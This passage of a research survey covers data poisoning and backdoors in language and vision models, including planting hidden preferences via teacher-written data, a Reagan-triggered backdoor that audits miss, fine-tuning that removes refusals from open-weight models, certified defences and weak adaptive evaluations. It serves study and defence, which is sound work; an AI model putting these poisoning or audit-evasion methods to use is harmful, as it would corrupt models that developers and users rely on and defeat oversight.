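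*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors. As Draganov and colleagues describe its findings, a small number of poisoned examples was enough, however much clean data surrounded them. If that holds, adding clean data doesn't protect a developer from these attacks, and an attacker's poison rate can be tiny. Adding clean data should help against Phantom Transfer, however, because it lowers the poison rate. A thousand poisoned examples are 20% of a dataset of 5,000, but under 2% of one of 52,000.

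The type of attack probably explains the difference. A backdoor's trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so clean examples never teach the model to ignore it. A general bias in favour of Catholicism has no trigger, so every neutral answer trains the model against it. Neither paper's result can be assumed to apply to the other type of attack, and a threat model for text needs to state both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data.

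The attack's success also depended on the type of request, which Draganov and colleagues sorted by how many reasonable answers it allowed. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended requests, such as telling a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to requests of medium or low openness. Still, adding poisoned answers to closed requests helped the attack more than adding clean answers, so even answers with little room for variation carried some of the preference.

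The attack's success depends heavily on the target. In a wider test, Draganov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour each of 30 public figures. On the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the share of answers naming the target rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and 48 for Nelson Mandela, but by less than 10 points for 19 of the 30. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the share changed by less than 10 points for 24 of the 30. This test was harder for the attacker than the main experiment, because a student has far more people than religions to choose from when asked for its favourite. Even so, an attacker promoting one particular person could not count on success. The attack became more effective as the models grew, so larger models may be more exposed.

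Published attacks can fail outside their original setting, just as defences can. The attacks that Li and colleagues re-ran included a backdoor planted in one language that was supposed to work in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Questioning the finished model

Draganov and colleagues think defenders should put more effort into examining trained models, and their own audits give this some support. They compared Gemma-3 models trained on the pro-Reagan data with one trained on clean data. When they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, another language model flagged every audit of a poisoned model as suspicious, but also 30% of the audits of the clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds longer conversations with a model, hardly distinguished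 the poisoned models from the clean one. A third method, which has the model complete openings like "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results.

The audits did much worse when the preference was hidden behind a trigger. To plant this backdoor, the researchers had a teacher model reword the requests with a fondness for Reagan and answer them with a fondness for Catholicism. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The student models then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. An auditor who doesn't think to mention Reagan would see mostly normal answers.

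All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning to plant a preference. They don't establish that the same method could make a model write insecure code, or that it would work in pre-training or through preference data. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't run a formal test with human reviewers.

### Looking for influential examples

At least one defence from 2026 kept most of its effect in adaptive tests, though its designers ran the tests themselves. The defence, presented in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), protects models that summarise documents. The attacker alters the summaries in the fine-tuning data so that the model reverses a document's sentiment, adds toxic language, distorts facts or introduces bias against a group.

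The defence estimates how much each training example affected the model. For a training example $i$ and a trusted example $t$, the influence is

$$I(i,t)=-\nabla_\theta L_t^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_i,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on an example and $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters $\theta$. The formula approximates how the loss on $t$ would change if example $i$ counted for slightly more in training. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so Thota and Nilizadeh use a fast approximation. They take the examples with the most influence, check those for signs such as a summary whose sentiment contradicts the document, and then reverse the training steps for the ones that fail.

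This restored an average of 85.3% of the model's original behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh then tried four adaptive attacks, including poison with only moderate influence and poison spread across training batches, and the defence still restored 78% to 82%. A second defence, for people who have the model but not its training data, measures how much the summaries change when someone rewords a document without changing its meaning. It detected every poisoned model in the ordinary tests and 95% to 98% in the adaptive ones.

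These are good results for the attacks in question, but they differ from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that reversing the training steps did little against targeted poison in GPT-2. The kind of poison may explain the difference. A summary that contradicts its document is visibly wrong on its own, and a modest number of such summaries must produce the attack's whole effect. In Phantom Transfer, the effect is spread across tens of thousands of examples, none of them visibly wrong. Searching for highly influential examples and then checking them for known faults would therefore probably miss the poison, though it would take an experiment to be sure.

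### When the attacker trains last

A poisoner has to act before the defender trains the model. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, an attacker can act after the defender, fine-tuning the model on harmful data until it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers have proposed ways to train a model before release so that this fine-tuning fails or ruins the model.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen of these defences and tested six on four models. They ran the same harmful fine-tuning for longer, at three learning rates, without adapting the attack to each defence. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527,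 compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

One defence, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr-7B. It kept the model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tests compared with 0.66 for the undefended one. In some other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general abilities. Each run used a single random seed, and a longer attack might still defeat VAA on Zephyr.

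Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the six defences they tested delay harmful fine-tuning but don't prevent it. They didn't test defences that rely mainly on removing harmful information from the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked two other defences, TAR and SEAM, without any fine-tuning. They report success rates of 16% to 96%, depending on the model and the test.

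## What do mathematical guarantees add?

Testing can only put an upper bound on a defence's robustness. A proof that covers every attack within a stated limit adds a lower bound:

$$\text{certified robustness}\;\le\;\text{true robustness}\;\le\;\text{measured robustness}.$$

If the damage from the best known attack is close to the proven maximum, a better attack can do little more. A proof can cover every attack without listing them because it relies on a limit that applies to them all. For instance, poison has to get past the filter to have any effect, and eight poisoned examples can affect at most eight separately trained models.

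### A limit on the total damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who filter out unusual examples and then train a linear classifier. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples, $r$ the number of poisoned examples divided by $n$, and $F$ the set of points that the filter accepts. For any weights $\theta$, the average loss after training can't exceed

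$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;r\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The first term is the loss of these weights on the clean data. The second is the most loss that poison could add, which happens if every poisoned example sits at the accepted point that the weights fit worst. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's loss on the combined data is no higher than that of any other weights. Every choice of $\theta$ therefore gives a valid bound, and Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the lowest.

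For example, if a set of weights has a clean loss of 0.05 and the worst accepted point has a loss of 2, then with 3% poison the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained model gets at most 11% of the clean examples wrong. If the filter accepted a point with a loss of 30, the bound would be 0.95, which is almost useless.

This bound applies to the error on new data only if the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data and the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. The bound itself also requires a loss function with no local minima worse than the global minimum, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

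Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender a distance filter and a slab filter that used the true class centres, which poison couldn't shift. With 30% poison, they certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they ran caused more than 4% on either. On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, and the bound was far above what the attack achieved. The reviews have 89,527 word features, including many that are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These irrelevant features enlarge the region that the filters accept without moving the classes further apart.

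The 7% guarantee holds only for a filter that knows the true centres, which nobody can build. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify the two image datasets with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centres and tilt the slab, and the error rose to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

The calculation also requires the clean data, which a defender who suspects poisoning doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues meant it for comparing defences on known datasets at the design stage. Koh and colleagues later left open whether the calculation could include the loss filter, one of the five defences they attacked.

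### Votes from separately trained models

A limit on average error doesn't protect any particular prediction, so it does little against a targeted attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a guarantee for single predictions that also works with neural networks. The defender splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

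If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of insertions and deletions that can't change the answer is

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The classes are numbered, and ties go to the lower number. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

In an example with 50 models, 30 vote "dog", 14 vote "cat" and 6 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a dog vote into a cat vote, which reduces dog's lead of 16 by two. Eight poisoned examples could therefore tie the vote at 22 to 22. If ties go to dog, eight can't change the answer. If ties go to cat, the defender can guarantee the answer against only seven, when dog still leads 23 to 21.

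Altering a training example can count as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version. The new version may fall into a different part of the training data, so that one model loses an example and another gains one. A guarantee for eight insertions or deletions therefore covers only four alterations.

The rule that assigns examples to parts must depend only on the example itself. Levine and Feizi used the sum of a picture's pixel values. If they had assigned pictures by their position in a list, inserting one at the top could have moved all the others to different parts. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that training on unchanged data would produce the same model. An attacker who knows the rule can choose which models to poison, but the calculation already assumes the most harmful choice.

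The table shows their results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
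| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

With $k$ models, the guarantee can't cover more than $k/2$ changes. Using more models can therefore strengthen the guarantee, but it leaves each model with fewer training examples. Twenty images per model are enough for an accurate vote on MNIST, while CIFAR-10 models need far more. An ordinary network gets about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly 25 percentage points more than the defended models, whose guarantee covers nine poisoned images.

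The guarantee reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole training set without using the labels. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee covered 392 changed labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If a usable CIFAR-10 model needs 1,000 pictures, the 50,000-picture training set can tolerate about 50 poisoned ones. According to the paper, partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit when its models learn from as few examples as possible, and so does the refinement in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).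 The conjecture is unproven. If it is right, there is little room to improve on these defences except by using models that need less data.

### Looking inside the voting models

The voting guarantee assumes that one change can flip any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker must change to flip each vote. In the 30-to-14 example, with ties going to dog, the attacker needs to flip nine votes. If each flip takes at least three label changes, the attacker needs at least 27 changes, so the guarantee covers 26 instead of eight.

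On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could guarantee robustness to a median of 219 label changes with only 10 models, compared with 173 when they used 1,000 models of the same type. They argue that heavy partitioning may be unnecessary. They improved the guarantee for a small number of models, but Levine and Feizi's older figure of 392 is higher than both of theirs. The older figure also refers to half of all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only the images that the model classifies correctly.

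They also certified a single model trained on all the data, and some predictions withstood up to 1,000 label changes. Their main calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For real networks, the figures are approximations that become more accurate as the network gets wider.

### Randomness in training

In randomised smoothing, the defender trains many models on randomly changed versions of the data, such as small random samples, and uses the most common prediction. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the training set and each model trains on 100 random examples, about 90.5% of the models train on no poison at all. The poison can then shift at most 9.5 percentage points of the vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so it cannot change the prediction if the lead is more than 19 points, whatever the poisoned examples look like.

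The defender can also add random noise to the examples, which helps if the attacker can alter each one only slightly. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combined sampling with noise on the pictures, the labels and the input the model has to classify. They trained 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They estimated the vote from a finite number of models, so each certificate has a chance of error, which they set at 0.1%.

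Differential privacy leads to a similar guarantee. It comes from privacy research, where the aim is to keep anyone from telling whether a person's data were in the training set. Let $M(X)$ be the result of a randomised training procedure on data $X$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two permitted datasets $X$ and $X'$ and any set of outcomes $B$,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in B]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in B]+\delta.$$

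A prediction that has probability $p$ after training on clean data has a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p-\delta)$ after training on poisoned data. With two classes, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and $\delta=0.01$, a prediction that starts at 90% can't fall below 54%, so it keeps its majority. One that starts at 80% could fall to 48%, so the defender can't guarantee that it keeps its majority.

In practice, the defender limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. The guarantee weakens with each additional pass through the data and with the number of examples the attacker may change. In the simplest case, where $\delta=0$, changing ten examples makes $\varepsilon$ ten times as large. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that a 2023 certificate by Liu and colleagues did not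 fully account for the number of changed examples, and derives a corrected one. A certificate holds only if its proof is correct, but readers can check the proof without inventing an attack.

### Certified amounts as poison rates

The table converts the certified amounts into shares of the training set.

| Guarantee | Dataset | What the attacker may do | Amount covered | Share of training set | Test images covered |
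|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST | Insert or delete | 509 | 0.85% | Half |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete | 9 | 0.018% | Half |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 392 | 0.78% | Half |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 10 models | CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 219 | 0.44% | Half of those classified correctly |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one model | CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 1,000 | 2% | Some |
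| Rose and Oprea | MNIST, 1s and 7s only | Alter slightly and add a faint trigger | about 260 | 2% | Over 45% |

On CIFAR-10, the 1% poison rate common in backdoor papers is 500 pictures, about 55 times as many as partition voting covers. The attack that evaded SPECTRE with a faint blended trigger used 300. The targeted attack that Yang and colleagues examined needed only about 40 altered pictures, which count as up to 80 changes. For general poisoning of photographs, the guarantees therefore cover far fewer changes than known attacks make. They cover the usual poison rates only on an easy task, such as telling 1s from 7s, or when the attacker can only change labels. Even on the digits, Rose and Oprea's best settings certified nothing beyond a 3.5% poison rate.

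However, the certified amounts are worst-case figures, so an attack that exceeds them may still fail. They are also calculated as if the attacker could use a different poisoned set for each test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one set for all of them, so ten inserted images would probably change far fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 predictions.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) accounts for the shared budget. Its defence adapts a large pre-trained model to a new task with a handful of labelled examples. On one set of small photographs, it certified 96% accuracy with three poisoned examples, compared with 72% for an earlier method and about 60% for partition voting. With four poisoned examples and one budget for all test images, it certified 94%. Three or four examples are a large share of such a small training set. But the guarantee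 covers only the adaptation data, so it doesn't help if someone poisoned the original model.

Training many models takes less computation than it might seem, because each is trained on only a fraction of the data. By Levine and Feizi's timings, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and 3,000 MNIST models take about 13.5 hours. Prediction is the greater burden, because every prediction requires running all the models.

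That matters most for language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the voting approach to generated text. To save computation, it fine-tunes only part of each model, which makes answers faster but weakens the guarantee. Its certificates are also stronger for training on example answers than for direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data.

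Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with only 250 poisoned documents. Extra clean data didn't protect those models, but it could help a defender who trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their outputs by voting. With twice the data, the defender can train twice as many models on the same amount of data each, and so perhaps tolerate twice as many poisoned documents. Tolerating 250 would still require at least 500 language models.

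### Attacks outside the stated limit

A guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who breaks its assumptions. With a backdoor, for instance, the attacker changes the input as well as the training data. Partition voting guarantees that a picture with a trigger gets the same answer as it would have if the training data were clean. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects the user only if the trigger wouldn't work on a clean model. But in the tests of repaired models, Zhu, Liang and Wu found triggers that fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network 85% of the time.

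Joint certificates cover changes to the training data and the input together. One version combines partition voting with random noise on the input, which limits the effect of a faint trigger. Rose and Oprea's result of over 45% is also a joint certificate, which allows each digit to change by a distance of 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is the same as turning one black pixel white. Turning a two-by-two black square white is a change of 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a very small version of the classic patch. Their threat model also excludes inserting and deleting examples, which is how the spam senders attacked SpamBayes.

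Most certificates also assume that the attacker prepares all the poison before training starts, unlike the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) presents certificates for attackers who can react during training, such as people who give feedback to a model while it learns.

### Is a small bound worth having?

Defenders of certification can reply that a guarantee against nine inserted pictures will still hold in ten years, whereas a new attack can lower a measured score. An organisation can plan around the guarantee, for example by limiting how many examples it accepts from any one source. If it can verify who supplied each example, it could also put everything from one supplier into the same part of the training set. A guarantee of nine would then cover nine dishonest suppliers, however much data each of them sent.

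Partition voting is also more practical than the 2017 bound because the defender doesn't need the clean data. If two training sets differ by no more than the certified number of insertions and deletions, they lead to the same answer, whichever one is poisoned. The defender can therefore train the models on the data as received, count their votes, and work out how much poison it would have taken to change each answer. They could have a person check the answers with narrow leads. The certificate shows that poison up to that amount didn't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

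Mathematics can also identify some limits of the alternatives to certified defences. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies detectors that look for directions in which a small change to the input has an unusually large effect on the model's loss. It proves, in a simplified model of wide neural networks, that as the poison gets closer to the triggered input, this signal shrinks with the square of the distance while the backdoor keeps nearly its full strength. Penalising such sensitivity during training weakens the backdoor, but it also makes the model fit its data less well, so it reduces accuracy, as certified defences do.

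A certified defence can also stop attacks that its proof doesn't cover. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, training on separate parts of the data cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but an adaptive attack could raise that rate.

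## Why do published evaluations overstate robustness, and how should a claim be tested?

Of the 183 backdoor-defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Yet they write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know the defence.

They don't explain the contradiction. The 58% is the better figure because it comes from their paper-by-paper count and matches the weighted average of the other two, which are 55% for the 133 papers from AI conferences and 67% for the 48 from security conferences. The introduction may refer only to thorough tests, while the count may include any paper that even briefly considered an adaptive attacker. This is a guess, but considering an adaptive attacker can be very different from testing thoroughly against one.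 Most designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020 had run their own adaptive tests, yet all thirteen defences turned out weaker than reported.

On these figures, about 77 of the 183 papers didn't consider an adaptive attacker. The papers also tested against a narrow selection of fixed attacks. Most used between one and five, and the five most popular all date from 2021 or earlier. Only 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, without which a defence can appear to work perfectly even if it makes the model useless.

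### What the re-runs measured

Abad and colleagues also re-ran about 15 of the defences against five published attacks. They used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and four types of network. They ran over 3,000 experiments, and the ones that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

Many defences worked on one dataset and failed on another. PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor to counter the attacker's, kept about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and held attack success below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it held attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, models trained with Metasift were only 12.6% accurate even when the data contained no poison, while another defence kept 82% accuracy.

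These are failures to generalise. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that some of the re-runs used adaptive attacks, but the five attacks they list are all fixed, and they don't report adjusting any of them to a particular defence. A defence that passed every re-run could still fail against an attacker who had read the paper describing it.

The re-runs may also make some defences look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably led them to underestimate several. Metasift might do much better on CIFAR-100 after some tuning.

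Chance can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Across ten repeats of one experiment, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a paper that reports a single run may be reporting an unusually good result.

### Two defences tested by their designers

The quality of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker is allowed to change, how long they search, and whether they attack the whole defence. Papers from 2025 and 2026 show how a test can fall short in each of these ways. These examples are illustrations, and a different selection might look better or worse.

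*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on triggers being easier to learn than real objects. It adds a small branch, the shortcut, which runs alongside the main network from the input to the final layer. Early in training, the shortcut learns the trigger faster than the main network. Extra loss terms then push the two branches to disagree, which keeps the trigger in the shortcut, and the defender deletes the shortcut after training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten fixed attacks succeeded 94.5% of the time on average without the defence and 0.4% with it.

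Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP, the public image model, to check the labels. Their defence, CGD, gives each training picture $x$ with label $y$ the score

$$S(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model assigns to the label. A label with a probability of 90% scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. CGD calculates the score once with CLIP and once with the suspect model early in its training. A high score from CLIP suggests a wrong label. A low score from the suspect model suggests that it learned the picture unusually quickly, perhaps because of a trigger. CGD treats a picture as poisoned if it is among the highest 10% by CLIP's score or the lowest 10% by the suspect model's, and trains the model to unlearn it. Eleven fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged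 97.2% success without CGD and 0.2% with it.

Both teams then tried to break their own defence on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Poison that the model learns slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Shortcut | Poison that the shortcut struggles to learn | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Shortcut | Poison whose representations resemble clean ones | 80.8% | 1.9% |
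| CGD | Trigger with random patches hidden | 100% | 1.0% |
| CGD | Faded trigger | 91.1% | 1.7% |
| CGD | Faded trigger with random patches hidden | 95.9% | 2.4% |
| CGD | Pictures that mix two classes, labelled as a third | 77.7–85.0% | 0.3–1.2% |

### Did the attacks break the assumptions?

The attacker in the shortcut experiments had all the clean data and knew the network's design. They trained a stand-in model and used it to search for the best faint pattern to add to each poisoned picture. In the second attack in the table, the pattern worked on the stand-in, where the shortcut branch responded to the trigger only 56% of the time and the main branch almost always did. But when the defender trained a new network, its shortcut still absorbed the poison, as the defence assumes it will.

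Zhu and colleagues explain that the patterns transfer poorly from one training run to another. A real attacker would have the same difficulty, which counts in the defence's favour. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues had met this problem when they attacked ProGNN, and solved it by designing the poison against several models trained with different random seeds. Zhu and colleagues don't report trying that. Their search also made only 10 passes through the data, while the defended model trained for 200.

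The stand-in also left out the most important part of the defence, the four extra loss terms that control what each branch learns. In the formulas that Zhu and colleagues give, it trains only on the ordinary classification loss. In their own experiments, five fixed attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average without those terms, and 0.5% of the time with all four. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed the poison against a version of the defence that barely works.

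Another of their experiments suggests a more promising attack. On a smaller network, the fixed attacks WaNet and Dynamic succeeded about 1% of the time when the shortcut had two blocks of layers, 82% and 86% of the time when it had one, and 80% and 65% when it had three. The shortcut's size made little difference against simple triggers such as BadNets, but against complicated triggers the defence seems to work only when the shortcut's capacity suits the trigger. An attacker can't resize the shortcut but can choose how complicated to make the trigger. This might not work, but a designer who had seen these results could have tried it.

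The mixed pictures used to test CGD had a simpler flaw that made them badly suited to attacking it. Xu and colleagues themselves explain that CLIP may not clearly favour either of the two classes in the picture, but it still gives the third class a low score, which makes the wrong label easy to detect. To get a wrong label past this check, an attacker needs a picture for which CLIP gives that label a high enough score. CLIP is public, so the attacker could check every picture before submitting it.

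The hidden and faded triggers were a better test. The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so there is no wrong label for CLIP to detect, and the triggers are weak, so the model learns them slowly. Some poisoned pictures got past the first stage of CGD, but Xu and colleagues report that these carried too little of the trigger to do much harm. This is good evidence that evading CGD weakens the attack. However, they tried only one setting for each change, hiding half of the trigger's 16 patches or fading the trigger to 50% opacity. A search over many settings and trigger patterns might find a combination that evades the defence and still works.

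Xu and colleagues also tested CGD with a weakened CLIP. It still worked when they added random noise to CLIP's outputs, but an attacker would choose the errors. It also worked when CLIP itself had a backdoor, but that test used the BadNets trigger, which is easy to detect from the suspect model's score, so CGD didn't need CLIP.

CGD clearly failed in one case. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, CLIP was only 13.4% accurate, and a fixed attack called BPP still succeeded 100% of the time. CGD depends on CLIP against at least some attacks, so the most important attack to try is one designed to fool CLIP.

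### Results that don't add up

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested their defences for summarisation models against adaptive attacks, but their paper gives two different accounts of the results. In the introduction, they list four attacks and report that the defence restored 78% to 82% of the model's original behaviour. The results section covers three attacks and gives recovery rates of 89% and 91% for the two that apply to the training-data filter.

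One of those two attacks used equal shares of poison with high, medium and low influence on the model. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the defence finds, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Even 73.8% may be too high. The defence first selects the 20% of examples with the most influence, then checks only those. On one model, BART-Large, this selection contained 86% of the poison that reverses a document's sentiment, yet the reported recall was 93%. The defence can't find poison outside the selection, so the reported recall probably counts only the poison within it. If the same applies to the adaptive test, the 73.8% excludes all the low-influence poison that the first step missed, even though the attack was designed to hide poison from that step.

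The second defence disturbs the opening sentences of a document and measures how much the summary changes. Thota and Nilizadeh describe an attack that avoids those sentences, but judging by their results, they changed which sentences the defender disturbs and left the poison as it was. Their test shows that the defence works when it disturbs other sentences, but not whether it works against poison designed to pass it.

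They conclude that "at least one defense remains effective" against every strategy, because the audit still flagged the poisoned models when the filter became less reliable. But in their threat model, the defender chooses one of the two defences, depending on what the defender can access. The audit's margin was also small. Spreading the poison's influence lowered the average score from 8.5 to 8.1, and the audit flags a model at 7.5. None of their attacks searched for poison that would lower the score further.

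The recovery rates have another weakness, because the evaluation checks whether the model has recovered with the same sentiment classifier, toxicity detector and fact-checking tool that the filter uses to find bad summaries. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns about this problem in research on language models. If a defence and its evaluation use the same judge, the evaluation can't reveal the judge's mistakes. A poisoned summary that the sentiment classifier misreads could pass the filter, and the model trained on it could then pass the recovery test.

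### Incentives and the cost of retraining

Abad and colleagues blame incomplete testing partly on pressure to publish quickly and partly on a lack of clear guidelines. They infer the pressure from the growing number of defence papers and didn't survey researchers.

Incentives could lead honest designers to run weak adaptive tests. A designer who breaks their own defence has a weaker paper, or none. If they try a poor attack, its low success rate looks the same in a results table as that of a strong attack against a strong defence. Designers therefore have much more reason to keep working on the defence after a successful attack than to keep working on the attack after a failed one. This is an inference, and these papers provide no direct evidence for it. The higher share of adaptive tests at security conferences would fit with stricter reviewers there, but the papers may differ in other ways.

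Retraining time is easier to measure. Zhu and colleagues report that training a small CIFAR-10 network with their defence takes 1,332 seconds. Testing 1,000 sets of candidate poison exactly, with one training run for each, would take about 15 days. DBD, an older defence, takes 13,691 seconds per run, so the same search would take 158 days. A slow defence may therefore look more robust than a fast one only because nobody had enough computing time to attack it properly, though an attacker with more computers might.

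The problem is worse for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't train clean models for comparison or change one factor at a time. Developers also train language models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one, so an experiment on one stage may overestimate or underestimate the danger to the finished model.

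Rando and colleagues wrote this in early 2025. Since then, Souly and colleagues have planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and other researchers have run many experiments on fine-tuning, which needs much less computation. Most academic researchers still can't afford to repeat full training runs of the largest models.

### Can attacks be overstated too?

Researchers who propose attacks also have reason to test them under favourable conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) compared poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the test setup and that existing attacks might not work in realistic settings. When Abad and colleagues re-ran the five attacks, two had little success on MNIST even without a defence.

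A weak attack can make a defence look good. When Zhu and colleagues tested BadNets on a small vision transformer at a 1% poison rate, the attack succeeded only 0.19% of the time without their defence, so the 0.13% success rate with it was little evidence that the defence worked. They noticed this and raised the poison rate to 10%, at which the attack succeeded 98% of the time without the defence and 0.8% with it.

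When papers overstate how well attacks work, that is a good reason to doubt claims about how dangerous poisoning is in the real world. But a defence still isn't robust if an attack has broken it in the setup its own designers used. For example, Qi and colleagues' adaptive backdoors worked almost as well after SPECTRE had cleaned the CIFAR-10 data as they did without a defence. The same attacks might be less effective on another dataset, so a broken defence may still be useful elsewhere.

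Average success rates can mislead in either direction. Researchers who test targeted attacks often choose the targets at random and report the average. A 30% average could mean that the attack has a 30% chance on every target, or that it always succeeds on three targets in ten and never on the others. Phantom Transfer was closer to the second case, since it worked well for a few public figures and had little effect for most.

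The average success rate across targets understates the danger from an attacker who can choose any easy target, but it can overstate the danger from one who needs a particular target, which may be among the hardest. A paper should therefore report the success rate for each target, or at least the spread. Defenders can use the individual rates to decide which predictions to give extra protection.

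The attacker in these experiments may also have unrealistic knowledge or control. Few outsiders have the victim's exact training data, and few could control a quarter of the participants in a large federated system. This is a fair objection to some of the attacks on filters and aggregation rules, but it is much weaker when the attacker knows only how the defence works, because about 80% of the papers in Abad and colleagues' review published their source code.

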